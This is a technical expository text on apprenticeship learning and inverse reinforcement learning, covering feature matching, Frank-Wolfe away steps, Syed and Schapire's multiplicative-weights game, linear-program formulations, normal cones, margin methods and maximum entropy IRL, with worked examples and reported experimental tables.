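Here f is half the squared distance to μE, which is assumed to be attainable, and C is the facial distance of the attainable set. This is the smallest distance between a face of the polytope, such as a corner or a side, and the polytope formed by the corners not on that face. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved the rate with a quantity called the pyramidal width, which Peña and Rodríguez later showed is equal to the facial distance. Their paper, *Polytope conditioning and linear convergence of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2015), relates the rate to the product of two condition numbers, one for the function and one for the polytope. The condition number of f is 1, the best possible, so only the polytope's condition number affects the rate here.

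The triangle in the example has a facial distance of 1/2, which is the distance from C to side AB. A and B are each 0.707 from their opposite sides. The formula gives ρ = 1/256 because it uses the general bound of 2√2 for the diameter. With the actual diameter of 1, ρ is 1/32, which guarantees that the distance to the expert's point falls by about 1.6% per round. At that rate, the distance would take 280 rounds to reach 0.01, but the algorithm reaches it in four.

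The guarantee gets weaker as the number of features grows. Deza, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues (2026) prove in *Facial Distance and Diameter* that for a polytope in d dimensions, the facial distance divided by the diameter is at most about √(2/d). Only a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron, reaches their exact bound. For d = 2 that bound is 0.866, while the ratio for the example's triangle is 0.5. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, the 64 feature totals always add up to 100, so the attainable set has at most 63 dimensions. If it has 63, the ratio is at most 0.177 and ρ is at most 1/256, even with the exact diameter in the formula.

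Real polytopes can have much smaller ratios. For a cube in d dimensions the ratio is 1/d, so ρ shrinks as 1/d². A single extra policy can also make the guarantee very weak. Suppose the example had a fourth policy whose point lay 0.001 beyond the middle of the side from B to C. The facial distance would be at most 0.001, and ρ at most about one in eight million, although the extra policy would hardly matter to a learner that only needed an accuracy of 0.01. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound the facial distance using the transition probabilities and features of a given problem.

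This guarantee fails if the attainable set has a curved boundary. *Conditional Gradient Methods* notes that the obvious extension of the pyramidal width to such sets gives zero. But if the boundary curves everywhere, as on a disc, the ordinary Frank–Wolfe method can reduce f at a rate of 1/T² instead of 1/T.

Zahavy and colleagues compared the methods with and without away steps in two small simulations, and away steps had a clear advantage in both. The first simulation was a 5 × 5 grid with a single rewarding cell. The second was a three-lane highway with two visible cars, where the features were speed, collisions and driving off the road. The researchers ran each method ten times, for 100 rounds on the grid and 50 on the highway, and plotted the distance to the expert's point on a logarithmic scale.

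These tests didn't meet the theory's assumption of exact solutions. The learner used Q-learning for a limited number of steps (300 on the grid and 1,000 on the highway) and estimated each policy's point from the same number of simulated runs. The advantage of away steps grew when these calculations were more accurate, probably because an away step depends on small differences between policies' points, which estimation error can hide.

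They also prove a guarantee for ordinary Frank–Wolfe with estimated points. The bound on the number of rounds is the same, but the number of simulated runs in each round must grow with the square of the round number, so the total over T rounds grows as T³. Since T is proportional to 1/ε², the bound on the total number of runs grows as 1/ε⁶.

### The 2004 experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithms on the grid of 128 × 128 cells and 64 regions. They gave each region a reward weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive weight otherwise, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. The expert was optimal for this reward, and the starting cell was random. In every round, they solved the RL problem exactly.

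Both versions came close to the expert's point within 30 rounds, on average over 40 runs, when μE was known exactly. For a tolerance of 0.005, with feature totals rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound D²/ε² is about 2.6 million rounds, and Abbeel and Ng's bound with the logarithm is nearly 38 million. The first bound falls to 80,000 if we use the fact that the totals add up to a constant, but that is still thousands of times more rounds than either version needed.

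The projection version did slightly better than the max-margin version. This is surprising because optimising over the whole list gave an exact match in the three-position example. On the grid, either version can find only a small fraction of the corners in 30 rounds, so finding useful new policies probably mattered more than choosing the exact shares of old ones.

In a second grid test, the algorithms had to estimate μE from recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng compared feature matching with three ways of copying the expert. One copied the expert's actions cell by cell. The other two used the same action probabilities throughout a region, with one matching the expert's action frequencies there and the other always taking the expert's most common action. The region-based methods did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few recordings, but they never reached the expert's performance, because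 a good route often needs different actions within one region. Feature matching needed only a few recordings, and fewer still when the algorithm knew which regions had nonzero rewards.

However, the score for feature matching was the return of the best policy on its list under the true reward. A user who doesn't know the reward would have to test the policies to find the best one, or use the mixture instead.

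The driving experiment had no true reward. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Each of the five two-minute demonstrations gave 1,200 samples. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the authors picked a policy from its list by inspection.

This table compares the demonstration with the learned policy. The last column is the distance between them over the six features that Abbeel and Ng report out of 15:

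| Style | Collisions, expert / learned | Middle lane, expert / learned | Right lane, expert / learned | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.051 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.187 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.053 |
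| Right lane nasty: drive off the road, return to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0.000 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.037 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.006 |

Abbeel and Ng say that the learned policy imitated the style in every case, judging by how the driving looked. The numbers support this for four of the styles, but the nasty policy spent only 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the demonstrator, and more time in the other two lanes.

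This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a close match for the final mixture but not for any single policy. The nasty demonstrator split the time almost evenly between two lanes, and it may be that no single policy on the list does the same. The even split may also just reflect where the other cars happened to be during those two minutes. If the goal was to hit cars, the learned policy did slightly better than the demonstrator, with a collision total of 0.133 against 0.117.

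### Matching with policy gradients

The 2004 algorithms solve a complete RL problem in every round, which is too slow for large problems. Policy gradient methods avoid this by changing the parameters of a single policy, often a neural network, in small steps that increase its return. For feature matching, each step uses the reward weights w = μE − μ(π), which depend on the current policy.

In the three-position example, an agent could move immediately from position 0 to position 1 and then stay there with probability q at each step. At q = 1/2 its point is (2/3, 1/3), so w = (1/12, −1/12). These weights reward position 1 and penalise position 2, so following the gradient raises q. The updates stop at q = 2/3, where the agent's point equals the expert's, (0.75, 0.25). The result is a single stationary policy rather than a list or mixture of policies.

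Ho and colleagues developed this approach in 2016. Their simplest algorithm estimates both points from recorded runs, computes w from the gap between them, takes one gradient step and repeats. A second version limits how much each update can change the policy, which makes learning more stable. These methods guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

On 64 × 64 grids, the simplest algorithm found local optima that performed at least 98% as well as the globally optimal policies from Syed and colleagues' linear program. This test used a more restricted set of weights than the Euclidean ball. On a grid with 65,536 states, the algorithm took about 4 minutes, while the linear program averaged 10.

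Ho and colleagues also trained neural networks to drive on a simulated highway, using 610 sensor readings as input. The networks matched the human drivers only roughly. The one imitating an aggressive driver averaged 148 km/h, compared with the human's 158 km/h, and the one imitating an evasive driver averaged 110 km/h, compared with 150 km/h.

Jain and colleagues extended the idea to learned features in successor feature matching, which they presented in 2025. One neural network computes 128 features of each state. A second estimates ψ(s, a), the discounted feature totals that follow when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each update has four main parts:

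1. Estimate μE from the expert's recorded run.
2. Estimate the agent's own point μ(π) and set w = μE − μ(π).
3. Adjust the policy so that its actions have higher values of w·ψ(s, a).
4. Improve the networks for ψ and for the features.

Many recent methods train a separate network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and use its output as the reward. Training two opposed networks can be unstable. With linear rewards, no discriminator is necessary, because subtracting the agent's feature expectations from the expert's gives the reward that best separates the two among weights of a given length.

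For part 2, simulating new runs of every policy would be slow and noisy, so Jain and colleagues reuse old experience. Their method follows from the flow equations for occupancy measures. If ψ(s) is the current policy's totals from state s, then the discounted sum of ψ(s) − γψ(s′) over any policy's moves from s to s′ equals the current policy's point. For example, policy C has ψ(0) = (1/2, 1/2) and ψ(1) = (1, 1). Policy B moves once from 0 to 1, which contributes (1/2, 1/2) − ½(1, 1) = (0, 0). Its later moves from 1 back to 1 have a discounted total of one, so they contribute (1, 1) − ½(1, 1) = (1/2, 1/2). These contributions from B's moves add up to μ(C).

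They tested the method on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to run, walk, jump or stand. Each agent had one demonstration of 1,000 steps from an expert trained with RL, followed by a million steps of its own practice. Behaviour cloning (copying the expert's actions) and IQ-Learn (which infers the values of actions from the demonstration) also received the expert's actions. The other methods saw only states. GAIfO, MM and OPOLO all use discriminators. Averaging the reported returns by type of body gives:

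| Method | Uses expert's actions | Cheetah, 2 tasks | Quadruped, 4 tasks | Walker, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor feature matching | No | 797 | 793 | 834 |
| GAIfO | No | 831 | 564 | 709 |
| MM | No | 839 | 630 | 511 |
| OPOLO | No | 833 | 315 | 801 |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | 224 | 168 | 67 |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 4 | 240 | 63 |

Jain and colleagues report a mean return 16% higher than the competing methods, after scaling each task's returns between those of a random policy and the expert. Most of the gain comes from the quadruped. Successor feature matching had the highest return on six of the ten tasks, but it was slightly behind all three discriminator methods on the cheetah.

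It also depended less on the underlying RL algorithm. With an older, weaker one, its average return over the ten tasks fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and MM's from 624 to 420.

When a policy matches the expert on learned features, the usual bound on the difference in return still applies once training stops, but only for rewards that are weighted sums of those features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't ensure the expert's real reward is one of these without privileged information. They expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough to represent it, and offer the experimental results as evidence.

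The results vary greatly with how the features are learned. These are the average returns over the same ten tasks:

| How the features are learned | Average return |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next state from the features and the action | 810 |
| Separating the agent's states from the expert's | 731 |
| Reconstructing the state from the features | 707 |
| Predicting which action led from one state to the next | 555 |
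| Not learned (a fixed random network) | 553 |
| Estimating the number of steps between states | 534 |

The difference between the best and worst features is larger than the gap between successor feature matching and any of the three discriminator methods. On the quadruped's walking task alone, returns range from 129 to 849 depending on the features. Jain and colleagues used next-state prediction for their main comparison because it worked best on these ten tasks, which gives their method some advantage. Someone imitating an expert in a new setting would have no true returns to guide this choice.

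A low return can have two causes. The agent may have failed to match the expert's feature totals, perhaps because it never explored the right states, a problem that Jain and colleagues say their method does not solve. Or it may have matched the totals closely, but the features leave out what the task rewards. Returns alone don't show which cause is responsible, and measuring the remaining feature gap would reveal only the first.

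## Doing better than the expert when the signs of the weights are known

Feature matching keeps the learner's return close to the expert's, even when the expert performs poorly. Suppose the expert in the three-position example chooses policy A with probability 0.65, B with probability 0.15 and C with probability 0.2. The expert's point is then μE = (0.25, 0.1), because most runs never leave position 0. A learner that matches this point gets the same low return.

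Syed and Schapire (2007) avoid this in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* by assuming that the sign of each weight is known. A car's designer may not know how to trade speed against safety, but does know that crashes are bad. Replacing each bad feature with its negative makes every weight nonnegative, so more of any feature is never worse.

### A game against an adversary who picks the reward

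In Syed and Schapire's zero-sum game, the learner picks a mixed policy ψ and an adversary picks the weights, which must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The payoff is the learner's return minus the expert's. The learner wants it to be high and the adversary wants it to be low, so the value of the game is

v = maximum over ψ of the minimum over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μE ]

This is the max-min problem that underlies feature matching, except that the adversary can no longer choose negative weights, so it can't penalize a policy for accumulating more of a feature than the expert does.

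The value v is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the adversary moves first:

v = minimum over w of the maximum over ψ of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μE ]

Once w is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Some deterministic policy is optimal for it, so its return is at least the expert's, even if the expert randomises. The maximum is therefore at least zero for every w, and so is the smallest of these maxima. (An estimate of μE that no policy can achieve may still give a negative value. For the faulty estimate (1, 0.5) from earlier, v is −0.25.)

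### Above and to the right of the expert

A weighted average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them. The adversary therefore does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least, and the learner's guaranteed gain is the smallest of the differences μᵢ(ψ) − μEᵢ. In the example, this is the smaller of μ₁ − 0.25 and μ₂ − 0.1:

| Learner's policy | Point | Gain on φ₁ | Gain on φ₂ | Guaranteed gain |
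|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | (0.25, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.75 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| B with probability 0.15, otherwise C | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The last row is the best possible. The two totals never add up to more than 1, and the expert's add up to 0.35, so the two gains add up to at most 0.65 and the smaller one can't exceed 0.325. Since both gains in the last row are 0.325 and the weights sum to 1, the learner beats the expert by 0.325 under every allowed weighting.

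On a diagram, the points that guarantee a gain of at least g fill a quadrant that extends up and to the right from μE + (g, g). As g increases, its corner moves away from the expert along a 45° line. The learner's best point is where the quadrant last touches the triangle, at (0.575, 0.425). This point is 0.46 from the expert's, so it would be a poor result for feature matching.

The learner is not guaranteed to improve on the expert when the expert is already optimal for some allowed weights, because the adversary can choose those weights. For the expert who flips a coin between B and C, v is zero, and the learner's best reply is the expert's own point, (0.75, 0.25).

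The units of the features matter here too. If we double φ₂, the best reply to the expert at (0.25, 0.1) becomes (0.683, 0.317) in the original units. The learner now collects less of φ₂ because a smaller gain in the original units, once doubled, equals its gain on φ₁.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to write out a table of payoffs and solve a linear program. Here the table would have a column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many. Syed and Schapire instead use Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method, which only needs a way to find the best policy for given weights. Their algorithm, MWAL, starts with equal weights and repeats these steps for T rounds:

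1. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
2. Use an RL solver to find the best policy for the reward w·φ.
3. Compute that policy's point μ.
4. For each feature, convert the gain over the expert to a score between 0 and 1: gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μEᵢ) + 2)/4. This works because the features lie between −1 and 1.
5. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β raised to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 log n / T)).

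Since β is below 1, a higher score shrinks a feature's weight more, so weight shifts from features on which the latest policy did well against the expert to those on which it did worse. The algorithm outputs a mixed policy that selects each of the T rounds' policies with probability 1/T.

In the example, the weights start at (1/2, 1/2), and B and C tie for best. Suppose the solver returns B. B beats the expert by 0.75 on φ₁ but falls short by 0.1 on φ₂, so the weight on φ₂ rises and C becomes the best policy. C beats the expert by 0.25 on φ₁ and 0.4 on φ₂, which shifts weight back towards φ₁, but more slowly. B is best again after six rounds of C. After 20 rounds, the solver has returned B three times and C 17 times, which exactly matches the optimal mixture of 15% B and 85% C.

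Neither B nor C alone guarantees a gain of 0.325, so the learner needs the whole mixture, not just the last policy. The weights stay close to (1/2, 1/2) throughout, which are the adversary's best weights. With those weights, the best policy returns 0.5 and the expert returns 0.175.

The proof that this works in general has three steps:

1. Whatever the weights, the best policy for them beats the expert by at least v. The average payoff over the T rounds is therefore at least v.
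2. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret method. The average payoff exceeds what the adversary's best fixed weights would have given by at most a constant times √(log n / T)/(1−γ).
3. The average payoff of fixed weights against all T policies is their payoff against the final mixture. For every allowed w, the mixture therefore beats the expert by at least v minus the error in step 2.

The logarithm comes from the second step. The proof in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) tracks the relative entropy between the best fixed weights and the current ones, which measures how different they are. The relative entropy starts at no more than log n if the initial weights are equal, and it falls in every round in which the current weights do much worse for the adversary than the fixed ones.

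For an error of ε, the number of rounds grows as log n/((1−γ)²ε²), while Abbeel and Ng's bound for the projection algorithm grows as n log n. Zahavy and colleagues link the improvement to the choice of norm. The projection algorithm controls the Euclidean distance, but the game only needs to control the gap in each feature. The bound on the number of expert recordings improves in the same way, though Syed and Schapire believe this part of their analysis also applies to the projection algorithm.

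The advantage in rounds applies to problems with many features. When high accuracy is needed, Zahavy and colleagues' away steps have a better guarantee, because their number of rounds grows only as log(1/ε), whereas a no-regret method can't improve on 1/ε².

Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities. It estimates them from the expert's runs and assumes that any action the expert rarely tried in a state leads to a "dead state". This caution limits how much the learner can improve on the expert. For example, if the expert never left position 0, the learner would have no reason to leave it either.

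### Learning without an expert

If we set μE to zero, the same algorithm needs no demonstrations and finds the policy with the best worst-case return. In the example, that policy is C, whose return is 0.5 under every allowed weighting.

C can do worse than a particular expert. For example, an expert who follows B earns 1 when w = (1, 0), twice as much as C. Which policy is best also depends on where we set each feature's zero. If we add 1/2 to φ₂ in every state, all the second totals rise by 1, the adversary puts all the weight on φ₁, and B becomes the best policy. When we compare policies with an expert, such constants cancel because they raise the expert's totals by the same amount.

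### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds.

| Demonstration | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
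|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert hits cars and leaves the road on purpose. The projection algorithm reproduces this behaviour, while MWAL finds a policy that is better on all three features.

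The fast expert drives at top speed and ignores collisions. MWAL's policy has fewer than half as many collisions, but it doesn't slow down to avoid the rest. Syed explains that the true reward might depend only on speed, and then a slower car would do worse than the expert. No policy can exceed the top speed, so v is zero here, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. The actual result is better than that.

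The test without an expert is similar. Syed and Schapire call medium speed the best policy for the worst case, but a slow driver who never crashed or left the road would do equally well in the worst case. That driver would score 1/2 on every feature, and driving at medium speed raises only the speed score. So the worst-case objective alone can't explain why MWAL chose the faster policy.

### One linear program instead of many rounds

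Syed and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single linear program, LPAL, in 2008. Its unknowns are an occupancy measure x and a number y:

maximise y subject to y ≤ Σ φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − μEᵢ for every feature i, and the flow equations for x

Here y is the smallest gain over the expert. This works because the adversary's best choice is always a single feature, so n inequalities cover every allowed weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that the Euclidean ball of weights doesn't reduce to a finite list of inequalities in this way.

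The solution is an occupancy measure, which converts directly into a single stationary policy. In the example, the agent moves immediately from position 0. At position 1, x(1, stay) is 0.15 and x(1, move) is 0.425, so the agent stays with probability 0.15/0.575, or about 26%, at each step.

Syed and colleagues timed how long both methods took to reach 95% of an optimal expert's return on grids like Abbeel and Ng's. With 256 × 256 cells and 64 features, the linear program took about 10 minutes, and MWAL took 24 or 31 minutes, depending on its RL solver. With 48 × 48 cells and a feature for every cell, the linear program took 11 seconds and MWAL at least 23 minutes. However, the linear program needs the full table of transition probabilities, whereas MWAL can use almost any RL solver.

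The linear program did less well with imperfect experts. Syed and colleagues designed three drivers, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the others, and averaged the returns over 10,000 random weightings:

| Expert | Expert's return | MWAL | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

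In each of the three cases, there is a feature on which no policy can beat the expert, so v is zero. Any policy that is at least as good as the expert on every feature, including the expert's own, then solves the linear program. These solutions all have the same objective value, even if some are better policies than others.

Syed suggests that MWAL breaks such ties well because it tends towards a "lexicographic" optimum, which maximises the smallest gain, then the second smallest, and so on. He proves that the algorithm converges to this optimum when all the gains at the optimum are different, but shows that it can fail to converge to it when some are equal.

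### The price of assuming the signs

If the assumed sign of a weight is wrong, the learner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert. At (0.575, 0.425) the learner is 0.325 above the expert on both features, so its return differs from the expert's by 0.325 × (w₁ + w₂). If φ₂ is harmful and w = (0.3, −0.7), the learner's return is 0.13 below the expert's, whereas matching the expert's feature expectations would have given the same return as the expert.

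A designer who is unsure of the signs can give the algorithm each feature together with its negative, plus a feature that is always zero. For two features, the list is φ₁, φ₂, −φ₁, −φ₂ and 0. Nonnegative weights on this list can produce any reward whose weights on the original features have absolute values summing to at most 1. But a gain on φ₁ is now a loss on −φ₁, so the guaranteed gain is minus the largest gap, on any feature, between the learner's total and the expert's. It can't exceed zero and reaches zero only when the totals match exactly, so the game reduces to feature matching.

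The designer can also do this for only some of the features. Suppose we know that φ₁ is good but don't know whether φ₂ is good or bad. With the list φ₁, φ₂ and −φ₂, the learner must keep its second total at 0.1 but can raise the first. The value is still zero, and the linear program may return any point from (0.25, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1). MWAL does better here because the weight on φ₁ shrinks but never reaches zero, so B always has a higher return than A. The solver therefore returns only B or C, and the mixture approaches (0.9, 0.1).

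Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use a different kind of prior knowledge, a rough guess at the whole reward. They add a penalty to the game that keeps the inferred reward close to the guess. Without the penalty, their problem reduces to the earlier game-based formulation. They also point out that choosing the basic reward functions beforehand isn't trivial.

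Other recent methods also assume the signs are known, but compare the learner with each demonstration instead of the average. *Subdominance* measures how far a run is from beating a demonstration on every feature by some margin. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023) uses it for classifiers that have to be both accurate and fair, and *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) proves that a run with zero subdominance is at least as good as the demonstration under any nonnegative weights. Beating every demonstration is harder than beating their average. For example, the expert at (0.25, 0.1) sometimes follows B and sometimes C, and no policy can do at least as well as both on every feature, because that would require totals of 1 and 0.5.

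## What the expert's point says about the reward

Feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game both produce a good policy without identifying the expert's reward weights. But sometimes we need the weights, for instance to plan in a new environment or to understand an animal's behaviour. IRL then works backwards from the expert's point μE to find all the weight vectors under which that point is best.

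### The normal cone

If the expert is optimal for w, no policy has a higher return, so w·μE ≥ w·μ for every attainable point μ. In other words,

w·(μE − μ) ≥ 0 for every attainable μ

The vectors w that satisfy these inequalities form the normal cone at μE. It is a cone because multiplying w by a positive number keeps every inequality true. In a finite problem, checking the inequalities at the corners of the attainable set is enough. Geometrically, w is in the cone if it makes an angle of at least 90° with every vector from μE to another point in the set.

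The zero vector is always in the cone. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the full set of solutions and called its size the problem of degeneracy. Some of the ambiguity comes from constant rewards and the free choice of scale and zero point. Amin and Singh (2016) identify another cause in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is that two agents with different goals may behave identically in the environment where we watch them. Only this last kind of ambiguity matters for predicting behaviour in other environments.

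In the three-position example, suppose the expert always follows B. Comparing B with A gives w₁ ≥ 0, and comparing it with C gives w₁ ≥ (w₁ + w₂)/2, or w₁ ≥ w₂. B is therefore optimal when w₁ ≥ max(0, w₂). These directions run from (0, −1) round to (1, 1), an angle of 135°. The other points work the same way:

| Expert's point | Weights that explain it | Angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| A | w₁ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 | 135° |
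| B | w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂ | 135° |
| C | w₂ ≥ w₁ and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 | 90° |
| (0.75, 0.25), on the side from B to C | w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0 | a single direction |
| (1/2, 1/6), inside the triangle | w = (0, 0) | none |

The cones at the three corners cover all 360° between them, and sharper corners have wider cones.

For the expert at (0.75, 0.25), the comparison with B gives w₂ ≥ w₁ and the comparison with C gives w₁ ≥ w₂. The weights must be equal, so w is (1, 1) up to scale. An expert who is willing to follow either B or C therefore reveals the exact ratio of the weights. An expert who always follows B reveals less, because we learn only that position 1 is at least as good as the other two. In general, if the attainable set has n dimensions, the cone at a corner also has n, and the cone at a point in the middle of a d-dimensional face has n − d. The cone at an interior point has dimension zero and contains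 only w = 0.

All this assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. An expert who prefers B but carelessly drifts into C half the time has the same point, and we would wrongly conclude that they value the two features equally.

### Estimates near an edge

An estimated point can easily miss the edge. Suppose each recording of the coin-flipping expert contains only five states. A run of B has totals of (0.9375, 0) and a run of C has (0.5, 0.4375). With equal numbers of each, the estimate is (0.719, 0.219), which is slightly inside the triangle, so only w = 0 satisfies the inequalities. If the estimate were instead (0.76, 0.26), just outside the triangle, every positive w with w₁/w₂ between 0.92 and 1.08 would satisfy them.

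Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for rewards with one entry per state and an expert with a deterministic policy. For each state and each alternative action, they compute how the discounted visits differ between taking the expert's action and taking the alternative once before returning to the expert's policy. Each difference is a vector. A reward explains the expert if its dot product with every one of these vectors is at least zero, so all of them must lie on one side of a plane through the origin. What is possible depends on where the origin lies relative to the polytope that the vectors span:

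- If the origin is inside, no nonzero reward explains the expert.
- If it is on the boundary, some nonzero reward does, but the expert always ties with some alternative.
- If it is outside, infinitely many rewards explain the expert, and some make the expert's action strictly better than every alternative.

(Strictly speaking, a constant reward always satisfies the inequalities when every state has its own entry. The first case therefore needs a rule that excludes constants, such as fixing the reward at position 0 at zero, as the example's features do.)

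The vectors μE − μ in the example behave the same way. For the expert at (0.75, 0.25), the differences from B and C are (−1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, −1/4), and the origin lies exactly between them. A small error in either difference can move the origin inside or outside. Komanduru and Honorio study errors in estimated transition probabilities and conclude that no finite number of samples guarantees a correct reward in the boundary case. When some reward of total size 1 separates the expert's actions from the alternatives by a margin β, the number of samples their method needs grows as S² log(SA)/β², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

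So the expert whose exact point would tell us most is also the one for whom a small error does the most damage.

### Choosing by margin

For a decisive expert, the cone is wide and we need a rule for choosing a w from it. Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the expert's actions much better than the alternatives. Their method, as restated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025), gives each reward a score. For each state, it takes the expected value of the next state under the expert's action and subtracts the highest expected value under any other action. It adds these differences over all states, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The method chooses the reward with the highest score among those that make the expert optimal and have every entry between −r_max and r_max.

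If the expert follows B, the values from positions 0, 1 and 2 are w₁, 2w₁ and 2w₂. At position 0, moving leads to 2w₁ and staying to w₁, a difference of w₁. At position 1 the difference is 2w₁ − 2w₂. (Position 2 offers no choice.) With r_max = 1, the method therefore maximises

3w₁ − 2w₂ − λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

If λ is below 2, the answer is (1, −1). Between 2 and 3 it is (1, 0), and above 3 it is (0, 0). The first answer makes position 2 as bad as the limits allow, although the expert's behaviour shows only that it is no better than position 1. A λ between 2 and 3 removes this unsupported negative reward, but a λ above 3 also removes the reward for position 1.

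Zhu and colleagues show that the zero reward is always the optimal solution once λ exceeds some threshold. They suggest setting λ just below that threshold to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the expert's behavior. On a 16 × 16 grid, with the expert's full policy given, their program took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the same direction, and its optimal policy agreed with the true one in 94% of states.

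They also warn that the method tends to return zero for recordings of an agent that pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn, as animals often do in laboratory tasks. The combined behaviour isn't optimal for any single reward, much like a point inside the triangle. They propose splitting the recording wherever the subgoal changes and inferring a separate reward for each part, which requires a way to detect the changes.

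Komanduru and Honorio instead require every difference to be at least 1 and look for the reward that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For an expert who follows B, the constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is (1, 0).

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, compare whole policies and demand a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. A loss L(π) measures the difference, for example by counting the discounted visits on which π takes a different action from the expert. The method solves

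minimise ½‖w‖² + cζ subject to w·μE + ζ ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

where ζ allows some violation of the margins and c sets its price. If the expert follows B, policy A takes the wrong action on 2 discounted visits and C on 1/2. Without any violation, the constraints are w₁ ≥ 2 and (w₁ − w₂)/2 ≥ 1/2, and the shortest solution is (2, 0). A fixed margin of 1 over both policies would give (1, −1). The scaled margin asks for less over C because C is nearly right, so there is no need to make position 2 bad.

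To avoid listing every policy, Ratliff and colleagues find the policy that is best for the current reward plus the loss, then move w in the direction of μE minus that policy's point and shrink w slightly. Finding the policy is an ordinary planning problem, so they could use A*, a fast algorithm for finding routes. They intended the method for outdoor robots that plan from maps. After a demonstration that kept to the road, the robot's planned path in a different part of the map also kept to roads, while a demonstration of stealthier movement led to a stealthier path.

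(Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm also maximises a margin over policies, but only to find the next policy to add to its list.)

Margin methods work poorly when no reward weights give the expert a positive margin over every alternative. For the coin-flipping expert, the margins over B and C are (w₂ − w₁)/4 and (w₁ − w₂)/4. They add up to zero, so they can't both be positive, and the result depends on how the method penalises violations.

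### Maximum entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes this objection to margin methods and instead models the expert as someone who usually, but not always, chooses well. Many probability distributions over paths match the expert's feature totals, and the paper selects the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match.

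Let P(ζ) be the probability of path ζ and f(ζ) its vector of feature totals. The problem is

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μE and Σ P(ζ) = 1

To solve it, give each feature constraint a multiplier wᵢ and the last constraint a multiplier κ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + κ = 0

so that

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all paths

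The multipliers serve as reward weights. Two paths with the same return are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. A longer w describes a more consistent expert, whereas in the normal cone the length of w has no meaning.

To find w, maximise the probability of the recorded runs. The average log-probability per run is w·μE − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own average feature vector, so

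gradient = μE − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

This is the expert's features minus the model's features. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses the same kind of gap as the reward weights, whereas here the gap only changes the weights a little at each step. The function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and the features match there.

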